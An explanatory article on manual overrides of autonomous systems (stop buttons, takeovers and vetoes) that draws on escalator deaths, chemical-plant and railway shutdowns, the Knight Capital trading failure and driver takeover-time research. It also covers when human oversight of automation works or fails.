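# Manual override of autonomous systems: how it works, why it is left out, and who resists it

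## What a manual override is

A manual override is any means by which a person can stop an autonomous system, take control of it or reverse its decision while it is in use. A system is autonomous if it carries on with its task without someone operating it moment by moment, so the term covers self-driving cars, software that grades exams, and AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools so that they can run code, send messages or buy things. Overrides are older than all of these systems. The red stop button at the foot of an escalator is a simple example because anyone may press it, pressing it takes no training, and the danger is usually easy to see.

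Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) writes that surveillance video showed riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. About a dozen people walked by, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026). Two riders pulled at him briefly and moved on, but none pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

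The override was in place, with the signs the law requires, but for twenty minutes it made no difference. Proof that a system has an override does not show that anyone used it.

On July 31 the same escalator caught a woman's clothing. This time the person ahead of her hit the stop button, and the woman injured her hand (WHDH, 2026). Perez puts the delay at about two minutes. In June, passers-by had also stopped an escalator after someone's loose clothing caught in its step combs, and rescuers freed that person unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). After the February death, the transit authority had run a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. The campaign or the news coverage may have helped, and so may the fact that in July someone was standing just ahead of the woman when she fell. A few incidents can't separate these explanations, but the button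 at Davis station was available both times.

A conspicuous stop button makes both rescues and pranks more likely. Perez notes that Washington's transit authority once left its escalator stop buttons unpublicized because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider. The fear had some basis because an emergency stop is abrupt and can itself injure people (engineers distinguish several categories of stop partly for this reason). Such a prank is a wrongful override, meaning the override of a system that was acting correctly.

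### Stop, takeover and veto

Overrides differ in how much of the task the person takes over. A **stop** halts the system without giving the person control of the task. The escalator button is one example. In another, from the engineering body SAE International (2021), a driver stands outside a car and holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself, then lets go to stop the car when a dog runs into its path. In a **takeover**, the person performs the task in the system's place, as when a driver switches off the parking system and steers into the space by hand. A **veto** rejects or changes a single decision and leaves the system running, as when a warehouse manager sees that the software has ordered too much of a product and cuts the quantity.

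To stop a system, a person usually needs only to notice the danger. To take over, they also need skill and working controls. A veto may give them more time, but they have to know enough about the case to judge that the system got it wrong.

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) distinguishes an emergency stop from what it calls an intervention, a temporary change after which the system resumes its task. Suppose a car is parking itself and the driver sees a group of preschoolers approaching. An emergency stop would shut the system down, and someone would have to restart it. An intervention would hold the car until the children had passed, and then the car would continue parking. If the driver instead notices that the car is about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree, she can park it herself or have it change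 direction sooner just this once. In both cases, the system stays active in the background and later returns to its usual settings.

A blunt override can lead to mistakes. Herrmann gives the example of the brake assistant in trucks, which is meant to prevent rear-end collisions. Cars joining a highway sometimes cut in close ahead and trigger braking that the driver doesn't want, so some drivers switch the assistant off and occasionally forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended the assistant for a preset time would remove the need to remember. People also make the opposite mistake. Where a restart is slow or expensive, they avoid the emergency stop and let a faulty process run, or find some unofficial way around it.

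Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they demand. He applies the levels both to systems that control something continuously and to systems that decide one case at a time.

| Level | What the person does | Continuous control | Case-by-case decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the system or rejects its output | Holds the parking until children have passed | Delays an order until a storm is over |
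| 2 | Takes detailed control or changes one decision | Drives through a construction site | Adjusts the quantity in one order |
| 3 | Changes data, thresholds or rules for now | Lowers the speed on a scenic road | Removes priority handling from certain goods |
| 4 | Changes a setting to see what happens | Raises an alarm threshold to test a warning | Avoids one route to compare rush-hour times |
| 5 | Sets a change for a future period or type of case | Reduces watering for some days | Holds certain orders until a supplier updates its warranties |
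| 6 | Changes several linked processes and weighs side effects | Delays several household appliances until the sun returns | Holds an order on which other deliveries depend |

The ranking is based on reasoning about how much planning each act takes; Herrmann did no experiments to test it. Levels 1 and 2 match the ordinary idea of an override fairly well. Further down the table, the person is mostly adjusting the system in advance, so overriding the machine becomes harder to distinguish from configuring it. Herrmann would also allow a system to end an intervention that might lead into danger. This raises the question of override authority, the rule that determines whose command takes effect when the person's and the machine's commands conflict.

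### In the loop, on the loop, or neither

With a *human in the loop*, the system proposes an action and a person must approve it before anything happens. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself and a person can intervene. If nobody responds, a system that needs approval waits, while one that only allows intervention keeps going, as the escalator at Davis station did. Some systems give people no role during operation.

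Some writers define "in the loop" more broadly. Perez cites a definition from the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price that counts a person as in the loop whenever they can intervene in a particular decision. This would include much of what others call "on" the loop. According to European Union ethics guidelines cited by Herrmann, it may be neither possible nor desirable for a person to intervene in every decision cycle.

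For road vehicles there is a more exact scheme. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out six levels. At Level 0 the driver does all the sustained driving, and at Level 1 the car helps with either steering or speed. The rest matter more for overrides:

- Level 2: the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver watches the road and supervises throughout.
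- Level 3: the car does all the driving within set conditions, and a person must be ready to take over when it issues a request.
- Level 4: the car does all the driving within set conditions and deals with its own failures, so nobody has to stand by.
- Level 5: the car does the same on any road, in any conditions that a typically skilled driver could manage.

For both of the top levels, the US road-safety regulator's summary in NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* is "system drives, you ride".

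The levels also differ in how quickly an override takes effect. Under the SAE International definitions, automation up to Level 3 disengages immediately when the user asks, but at Levels 4 and 5 it may delay. A passenger can ask the car to reach a minimal risk condition, a safe state in which it is usually stopped and, where possible, out of traffic. The automation disengages only once the car has reached that condition or a driver is driving. The delay makes sense because the passenger may be unable to drive.

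A person can either drive a vehicle remotely or assist it remotely. A remote driver brakes and steers in real time and has authority to overrule the automated system, so remote driving is a takeover. A remote assistant gives advice or permission to a driverless vehicle, which keeps doing the driving. In one SAE example, a car stops for an object in its lane, a remote assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag, and the car proceeds on the assistant's instruction. If this counts as an override at all, it is closer to a veto than to a takeover.

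These levels describe the roles designers assign to people, whether or not people fill them. SAE International points out that a driver who neglects the road while the automation is on still has the role of driver. As at Davis station, having an override does not mean someone will use it, but the standard identifies a person whose job is to act.

### Why an override is not the same as oversight

Definitions of human oversight usually include some power to act. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, defines it in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as monitoring a system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene if necessary. But the same document lists as a common mistake the assumption that operators have real authority to override the system.

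Its example is the algorithm that Ofqual, the UK exams regulator, used in 2020 to standardize school grades based on each school's past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an External Advisory Group, which could give advice but could not veto or change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Operators may also have formal authority to override a system but be unable or unwilling to use it. The EDPS observes that they may hold back because they fear the consequences if the system turns out to have been right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. The law firm DLA Piper notes that a governance document may describe a person as "in the loop" while the actual process leaves that person little time. Assessing an override therefore requires asking what the operator can do in the time available and what consequences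 they would face for doing it.

A machine can also stop itself. In a chemical plant, when a reading crosses a threshold, sensors and valves can bring the process to a safe state, meaning that the halted system poses no unreasonable danger. This is not a manual override, because no person decides to stop the process. Perez argues that the safest design is sometimes a machine that stops itself and only then summons someone, and that oversight rules put a human exactly where the human is the weakest link. The Davis station case supports this, since an escalator that could detect a trapped rider would not have needed a passer-by. But an automatic stop depends on the machine detecting the problem, and the EDPS notes that automated systems often assess the limits of their own abilities poorly. A person with a stop button can respond to some of the problems the designers failed to foresee.

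### Two directions of resistance

Under the heading "Defer to People", Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, hold that systems must always allow users to override them, because people are accountable for the results even when the automation is in control. They treat manual override as only one part of deference, and also want designers to prevent a system's output from swaying human judgment too far. They based these rules on a review of 120 articles and two rounds of comment from practitioners, not on experiments, and say that the rules still need testing in practice.

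Developers may resist the principle by objecting to rules that require them to provide an override. Perez finds that no leading AI developer's safety framework treats the ability to interrupt a system as a design commitment, and that none provides for halting a model already running. This is weak evidence of opposition, since a company can have controls that its framework doesn't describe. Public arguments against a proposed rule, or lobbying to weaken it, would be much stronger evidence. A developer that supported such a rule, or built in an override before anyone required one, would count against the claim that developers resist.

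Users may also object, either to losing an override or to having one. The truck drivers who switch off their brake assistants evidently want some say over when the machine acts. But an override also means that someone must keep watch and may take the blame. Perez borrows a term from the researchers Elish and Hwang and calls a worker who absorbs blame without real control a "liability sponge". A worker could reasonably dislike both a machine that nobody on the floor can stop and a stop button that makes the worker answerable for a process too fast to follow.

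How common either kind of resistance is remains an open empirical question. A handful of well-known conflicts would reveal little about what developers or users typically do, because disputes attract more coverage than quiet acceptance does.

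## Stopping a machine without causing harm

Pressing a stop button takes no skill, so the difficult part is left to the machine's designers, who must make sure it stops without hurting anyone and stays stopped until somebody deliberately restarts it.

### From warning to restart

An early edition of the international standard for emergency stops (ISO, 1996) shows the process as a timeline that begins when a person becomes aware that a stop is necessary, before anyone touches the button. In a larger system, someone has to detect the danger, give the command and transmit it. Brakes or valves then have to act, the machine has to reach a safe state, and eventually somebody has to restart it. A stop can fail at any of these steps.

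Detection failed at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in November 2014. Alarms showed high pressure inside a manufacturing building, but the operators blamed a familiar problem, mostly water collecting in the vent pipes. The actual cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. Perez cites the case because the control room misread alarms that did sound.

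Sometimes the person who sees the danger has no authority to order a shutdown. US federal rules assign the emergency shutdown of hazardous chemical processes to "qualified operators". Other employees may refuse work they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them, but their refusal doesn't stop the plant. California went a little further after a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond. Any refinery employee in the state may now recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one.

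A command also has to reach someone who can carry it out, and the person who gave it needs to know that it has arrived. At Holland Park station on the London Underground in 2013, an electrical fault in a motor filled a carriage with smoke. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw no response and couldn't open the doors. About thirteen of them, including some children, climbed out of the ends of the carriages onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers. Much the same thing happened at Clapham Common in 2023, when about 100 people evacuated themselves.

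If the link to a remote-controlled machine breaks, a stop command may never arrive. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, therefore requires remote-controlled mobile machines to stop automatically if an expected signal fails to arrive within a set time. Where safety requires it, self-propelled machines must also have an emergency brake with an independent control in case the main brake fails.

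A stopped machine can start moving again if shutting it down also releases its brakes. On the evening of July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to keep up their pressure. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. This was a sensible response to the fire, but it let the air pressure leak away. The train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Canadian and US regulators responded with rules on how to secure a train once it has stopped.

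Restarting a machine too easily can also undo a stop. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the current emergency stop standard, requires the stop to stay in force until a person resets it. The reset must not start the machine; a person has to give a separate start command. Aviation regulators apply a similar principle to whole fleets. The US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, without setting a date for its return. It lifted the order twenty months later, once it had specified the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again.

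### Stop categories

Engineers distinguish the purpose of a stop from how the machine comes to rest. *Standards and options for e-stops*, an article in the trade magazine Control Design, describes confusing the two as a common mistake. An emergency stop is a safety function that a person triggers with a single action. A stop category describes what happens to the machine's power. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines these categories.

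A **category 0** stop cuts power to the moving parts immediately. The equipment maker Schneider Electric calls this an uncontrolled stop, since the machine then coasts, drops or brakes mechanically, depending on how it is built. A **category 1** stop uses power to slow the machine under control, then cuts the power once the machine has stopped. A **category 2** stop is also controlled, but leaves the power on afterwards.

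Cutting the power is often the safest way to stop a machine, but not always. Some lathes hold the workpiece with a magnetic chuck, and if the chuck lost power while the piece was spinning, the piece could fly off. For this reason, ISO says that equipment such as magnetic chucks and braking devices may have to keep running during an emergency stop. According to the technical article *Stop Categories*, a category 2 stop, which leaves the power on, suits a machine that needs power to stay safe, but it exposes anyone working on the machine to the hazards of live equipment. The article adds that the main international standards allow only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, while a Canadian standard also permits category 2. Designers choose a category by assessing the risks of the particular machine.

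ISO requires an emergency stop of any category to override all other functions in every operating mode, but the stop must not interfere with other protective functions, such as releasing a trapped person or suppressing a fire.

ISO also requires that the person pressing the button not need to consider what will happen next. The designer must therefore work out the consequences in advance, including how fast the machine should slow down and whether its parts have to stop in a particular order. If the designer can't meet this requirement, the button should not be available to everyone, or it should do something other than stop the machine at once.

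Both ISO and the European Union treat the emergency stop as a way to back up guards and other safeguards, not replace them. Neither requires one on machines where it would not reduce the risk. The EU says this may be because the button would not make the machine stop any sooner, or because it would not enable the special measures that the danger requires.

### How far a car travels before it stops

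A moving vehicle shows why designers can't simply choose the fastest stop. Suppose a car is traveling at 30 m/s (108 km/h, or 67 mph). Under steady braking, the stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration:

- Hard braking at 6 m/s²: 30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 75 m, in 5 seconds.
- Gentle braking at 2.5 m/s²: 30² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 180 m, in 12 seconds.

Every second of delay before the brakes act adds 30 m to either figure. If a wall is 75 m ahead, the car that brakes hard just stops in time, while the car that brakes gently hits the wall at about 23 m/s.

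Now suppose that the road ahead is clear but another car is following at the same speed. Its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². To avoid a collision, the second car needs a gap of 45 m if the first brakes hard, but only about 5 m if it brakes gently. Braking hard therefore helps a car avoid an obstacle ahead but makes it more likely to be hit from behind, and a passenger pressing a stop button may not know which risk is greater.

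Regulators cannot shorten these distances for a given speed and set of brakes, but, as Perez observes of trains, they can set operating conditions under which the physically possible stop is good enough. For example, halving the car's speed to 15 m/s cuts each braking distance to a quarter, or about 19 m and 45 m.

### Chemical plants and railways

Perez's comparison of an escalator, a chemical plant and a railway shows that the right to stop a system becomes more limited or is divided as stopping it becomes more dangerous.

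| | Escalator | Chemical plant | Railway |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopping involves | One button, with an immediate and generally safe effect | A staged shutdown; an abrupt one is itself hazardous | Alarms, brakes and signals across a network |
| Who may stop it | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Passengers raise alarms; drivers and controllers confirm them and can also act themselves |
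| What justifies a stop | A hazard that anyone nearby can see | Readings that cross thresholds set in advance | Conditions that the rule book lists for each role |
| Whose knowledge counts | Anyone's | Certified experts' and officials' | Passengers' and staff's |

For routine halts, an escalator uses a "glide stop", which slows the steps to a halt within 60 inches (about 1.5 m) so that riders keep their balance. The emergency button stops the steps at once, which makes sense when they have caught someone's clothing.

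A chemical plant needs an ordered shutdown because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control. An operator who cuts the power or closes a valve without regard to the state of the process may cause a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas, which the shutdown was supposed to prevent. Engineers therefore fix the sequence in advance and build several layers of protection. Operators respond to alarms, and if they fail, an automatic system shuts the process down. Relief valves and physical containment back up that system. Under US law, a court that halts work because of an imminent danger must likewise let people stay to shut the operation down "in a safe and orderly manner".

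On a railway, a stopped train is an obstacle to the one behind it, so someone has to stop that one too. The Metropolitan Railway's rule book of 1898 required the rear guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he reached a signal box sooner, clipping small explosive charges to the rail as he went. The wheels of a following train set them off, and the bang was the driver's signal to stop. If no further signal came, the driver had to treat its absence as a danger signal, much as the EU now requires a machine to stop when it stops receiving signals from its remote control.

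As trains became faster, they needed more distance to stop, so the guard had to walk farther to warn them. Railways replaced most of this work with radio, telephones beside the signals, and a wire that the crew clips across both rails. The wire makes the signaling system register the track as occupied, so the signals protecting it automatically turn to danger.

### Where stopping is the hazard

In some places, stopping is the worst thing a vehicle can do. A car that stops on a rail crossing because of a minor fault may be hit by a train that can't brake in time, so it should normally clear the crossing first. That may be difficult for an automated car if the fault has affected its steering or its view of the road. This is one reason a driverless car's minimal risk condition includes being in a suitable place as well as being stopped.

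Stopping a train in a tunnel can trap people with the smoke they are trying to escape. On current British trains, pulling the passenger alarm applies the brakes only if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, as Perez explains, the alarm only alerts the driver, who can stop at once or continue to a platform where people can get off safely. This is probably the right design for a fire in a tunnel, but it makes the response to the alarm more important, as the passengers at Holland Park found.

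An aircraft in flight can't stop. The nearest equivalent is to land, which takes time and requires a pilot or system that can still fly the aircraft. When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, its order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air complete their "soonest planned landing".

The Machinery Regulation addresses the same problem for autonomous machines that move around a site. A remote supervisor may stop such a machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, but only if the supervisor can see the area where it moves and works. The machine must not operate when the supervisory function is inactive.

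### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Software has no momentum, but it can do great damage before anyone works out what to switch off. On August 1, 2012, the US brokerage firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the morning in detail. It is a settlement order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

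Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In the days before August 1, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on, so customers' orders that arrived with the setting started the old function on the eighth server. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that stopped the old function when an order was complete, and had not retested the function. As a result, the server kept sending orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

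Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that referred to the router and identified an error in the old function. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a nominal limit of $2 million. But their monitoring tool didn't display the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. It also wasn't connected to the flow of orders, so exceeding a limit didn't stop any of them.

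Knight had not told its staff when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market, and it had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. Its engineers tried to find and fix the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers then ran the old function as well, and the losses grew.

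That mistake is a good argument for a simple stop. The engineers were trying to repair a system they didn't yet understand, when they could have disconnected it without diagnosing the fault. Disconnecting it would have disrupted service to customers who relied on the router, which normally handled about one percent or more of all trading in US-listed shares. That disruption looks small in hindsight, but it may not have looked small at 9:35 that morning to someone who suspected a minor glitch.

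Halting the router didn't put Knight in a safe state either. The firm still had to unwind about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and about $3.15 billion of bets against other shares. The loss pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Halting an AI agent poses a similar problem, because instructions it has already sent remain in effect.

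The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, already covered such failures. The SEC had adopted it in 2010 for brokers that connect directly to exchanges. Brokers must have controls designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with abnormal prices or sizes, and apparent duplicates. They must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

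The required limits are mostly automatic because a person is too slow to check thousands of orders as they go out. Knight had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies of one trading group when they exceeded their limits, but it had nothing comparable for the router. The SEC also concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the episode. Catching the error before the market opened would have been the best remedy, followed by blocking the bad orders automatically, and then by a good manual stop.

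### Bringing back buttons

Knight's monitoring tool gave people information without a means of acting on it. *Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that touchscreens and menus often separate controls from the information people need to use them. One of its examples is the collision of the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain, whose steering and throttle controls were inside digital menus, though the paper also cites inadequate training as a cause. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has announced that a car will need physical controls for certain essential functions to earn its highest rating.

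Goedicke and colleagues propose buttons and switches that move by themselves to show what an automated system is doing. A button that connects a generator to the power grid could be hard to press until the two were synchronized, then become easier. If the temperature or pressure in a chemical plant was approaching its limit, the cover over the emergency stop button could open. The operators would see that the system was uncertain and could decide whether to stop it.

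The idea is attractive for La Porte-style failures, in which people see an alarm but don't grasp how serious it is. But a cover that opens when the system detects trouble stays closed when the system misses it, which is when a manual stop matters most. The European Union requires emergency stops to be clearly visible and quickly accessible, and ISO requires them to work at all times. A designer could therefore safely make the button more prominent in a crisis, but shouldn't make it harder to reach beforehand. The proposal is still a concept with some early prototypes, and nobody has shown that such buttons improve operators' decisions.

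### What it costs to add a stop

The most familiar problem is needless activation. One British train operator, Greater Anglia, recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. Railways have long tried to deter misuse with fines. A London alarm handle from 1933 carried a warning of a £5 penalty for improper use. Machine builders can put a shroud around the button to prevent accidental presses, though any such guard may also slow deliberate ones.

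A stop mechanism adds parts that can fail, and the designer has some choice about how they fail. In many plants, losing power or a signal puts the process into its safe state. A broken wire then causes an unnecessary shutdown instead of leaving the plant without protection. This is usually the better way to fail, but it has drawbacks, especially where shutting down and restarting are themselves risky.

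The same choice arises when engineers add a second sensor. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of real dangers and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days, and sensors fail independently. If either of two sensors can stop the plant, the system misses only 0.01% of dangers, but false alarms stop the plant on about 2% of days. If both must agree, the system misses about 2% of dangers, and false alarms stop the plant on only 0.01% of days. If there are three sensors and any two can stop the plant, both rates are about 0.03%. The third sensor is expensive, and these figures no longer hold if a single mistake can disable all three, such as a technician calibrating them all wrongly.

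People also have to test a stop, because a jammed shutdown valve looks like a working one until somebody needs it. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to enable users to test safety functions, where applicable, and to supply the special equipment needed for the tests. A full test may mean halting production, so operators have a reason to postpone it.

Finally, attackers can target a stop that runs on software. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. It was designed to reprogram the safety controllers, which bring the plant to a safe state. An attacker who controls such devices might shut a plant down at will or, far worse, keep it running when it needs to stop. Perez notes that investigators discovered Triton only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The plant stopped needlessly because the controllers had defaulted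 to a safe state.

This tradeoff is hardest for remote stops. A machine with nobody on board needs a stop that works from a distance, but every connection that allows this could also let an intruder in. The Machinery Regulation requires remote-controlled machines to respond only to their intended control units, and requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attacks. Machines must also keep evidence of any changes to their software. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, so it makes sense to keep at least one layer of protection that doesn't depend on software, such as a mechanical relief valve, which an attacker can't reprogram over a network.

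## Giving control to a person in time

A takeover works only if the person is ready to do the machine's task, whatever they were doing a moment earlier. The person in an automated car may have been watching a film, and at highway speed the car travels 30 meters every second while they find out what is wrong.

### The steps of a takeover

A Level 3 car does all the driving until it signals the driver to take over. If it approaches roadwork that its software can't handle, it sounds a chime. The driver, who may be watching a film, has to notice the chime, look up, and understand the situation, for example that the lane is closing and a van is alongside. The driver then has to choose between braking and changing lanes, get hands and feet to the controls, and act. Even after that, the steering may be unsteady for a while.

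Researchers compare the *takeover time*, which runs from the request until the driver intervenes, with the *time budget*, which is how long the car has before it reaches the obstacle or the limit of what it can handle. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, calls the time budget minus the takeover time the "takeover buffer". A driver who needs 4 seconds of a 7-second budget has a buffer of 3 seconds. If the buffer is negative, the car reaches the obstacle or limit before the driver intervenes.

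The time drivers take to get their hands and feet into position varies little between situations, according to studies in the review. Most of the variation in takeover time probably comes from looking, understanding and deciding, which are harder to speed up.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The 520 mean takeover times from these studies averaged 2.72 seconds. At 30 m/s, a car travels about 81 m in 2.7 seconds. Hard braking from that speed takes another 75 m, so a driver with an average takeover time needs about 156 m to stop, roughly twice the braking distance alone.

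The means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but much of that range reflects what the experimenters asked people to do. In one study, participants only had to brake when they saw a red stop sign, and took 0.87 seconds on average. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

Comparisons within the same study are more informative:

| Condition | Change in mean takeover time | Change in distance at 30 m/s |
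|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s | about +40 m |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s | about +40 m |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | about +36 m |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | about +15 m |
| Watching or reading something hands-free | +0.29 s | about +9 m |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | about −30 m |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone | −1.41 s | about −42 m |

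The figures for closed eyes, traffic and type of alert each come from five or fewer studies. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues cite data from four manufacturers on 1,143 takeovers in real cars, with the manufacturers' mean takeover times ranging from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Those drivers were testing the cars and had reason to watch the road, so their times are probably a poor guide to how quickly someone absorbed in a film would take over.

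Averages also hide the slowest drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions happen at the extremes of the distribution. In one experiment, older drivers who were reading when the request came took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in twenty would need more than 7.8 seconds, and about one in a hundred would need more than 10.

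### Touching the wheel and driving well again

Researchers measure takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, commonly defined as turning the steering wheel by more than 2° or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. The measure doesn't cover whether that input was safe, so a driver who quickly swerves into another vehicle still records a short takeover time.

Drivers given little time to take over tend to do so quickly but poorly, because they overreact. One experiment gave drivers 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds. The mean takeover time was between about 2 and 3.5 seconds in every case, but the researchers still recommended allowing 15. Recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds in the studies that Liang and colleagues compare, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a good takeover. *Considering human/machine interactions*, by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, cites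 8 to 10 seconds as enough for a comfortable takeover.

Drivers take even longer to regain steady control. In a simulator study, *Transition to manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their steering after the automation switched off. A car traveling at 30 m/s covers more than a kilometer in that time.

Beyond some point, giving a driver more time to take over adds little safety, and a driver who is asked very early may look up, see an empty road and dismiss the request as a false alarm.

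### The ten-second rule

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that control their own steering and speed on roads with a barrier between the two directions of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. It originally limited these cars to 60 km/h and now allows up to 130 km/h. The regulation has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record.

When such a car asks the driver to take over, it must keep driving and escalate the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request, and brings itself to a standstill.

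At 30 m/s, the car travels 300 m in those 10 seconds. It should then brake at no more than about 4 m/s², and stopping at that rate takes another 112 m and 7.5 seconds. For an event it knows about in advance, such as its highway exit, the car must request a takeover early enough to stop before getting there if nobody responds. If it holds 30 m/s until it brakes at that limit, it must make the request at least about 410 m ahead.

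Drivers can't count on having 10 seconds in every emergency. After a severe failure, the car may begin its maneuver immediately. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver. In many simulator experiments, by contrast, only the driver can keep the car from hitting the obstacle.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, responded in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. It wants the role of the "fallback user", the person who must respond when the system needs help, to be clear and the same under every set of rules. It also opposes transferring responsibility to that person while the system is driving.

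### Why better automation can make takeovers harder

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. That person must also monitor the automatic system, although people are bad at watching for rare events. Their manual skills also fade without practice. When they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day. Bainbridge added that the first operators of automated plants had learned the work by hand, but later generations would not have that experience.

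Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, argued in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) that the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its human supervisors are to know what is going on and be able to take over. She called this the "automation conundrum."

Neither argument implies that automation makes a system more dangerous overall. Suppose a system fails once every 1,000 hours and its supervisor catches 90% of failures, so one gets through every 10,000 hours. Engineers then make the system ten times more reliable, and the supervisor, now bored, catches only half of its failures. One now gets through every 20,000 hours. If the system had become only three times more reliable, with the same loss of attention, one would get through every 6,000 hours. Fewer failures get through only if reliability rises by a larger factor than the share of failures the supervisor misses,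 which in this example rises fivefold, from 10% to 50%. In practice, that share is hard to measure because failures are rare.

There is good evidence that attention declines. Bainbridge relied on laboratory research suggesting that people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives examples from Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system that the driver must supervise throughout. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tested it in 2016 and wrote that he had missed exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". The US road-safety regulator later identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role, and concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged.

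Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest that the safety drivers who supervise test cars might become less effective as the cars improve, even if they stay just as attentive. Engineers fix the problems that safety drivers report, which tend to be the ones people notice easily. The remaining problems are increasingly ones that people are bad at catching.

The evidence on skill loss is more mixed. In 2009, ice on Air France Flight 447 caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The crew stalled the aircraft and it crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn and colleagues describe concern after the crash that automation had eroded pilots' skills, but the crew had also faced many confusing warnings, and one crash isn't enough to separate the two causes.

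*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), a simulator study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, tested the idea more directly with 16 airline pilots. Their instrument scanning and hand control were mostly intact, even when they reported practicing little. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing failed instruments. This suggests that Bainbridge was right about skill loss in general, but that pilots may need more practice at these mental tasks than at scanning instruments and handling the controls.

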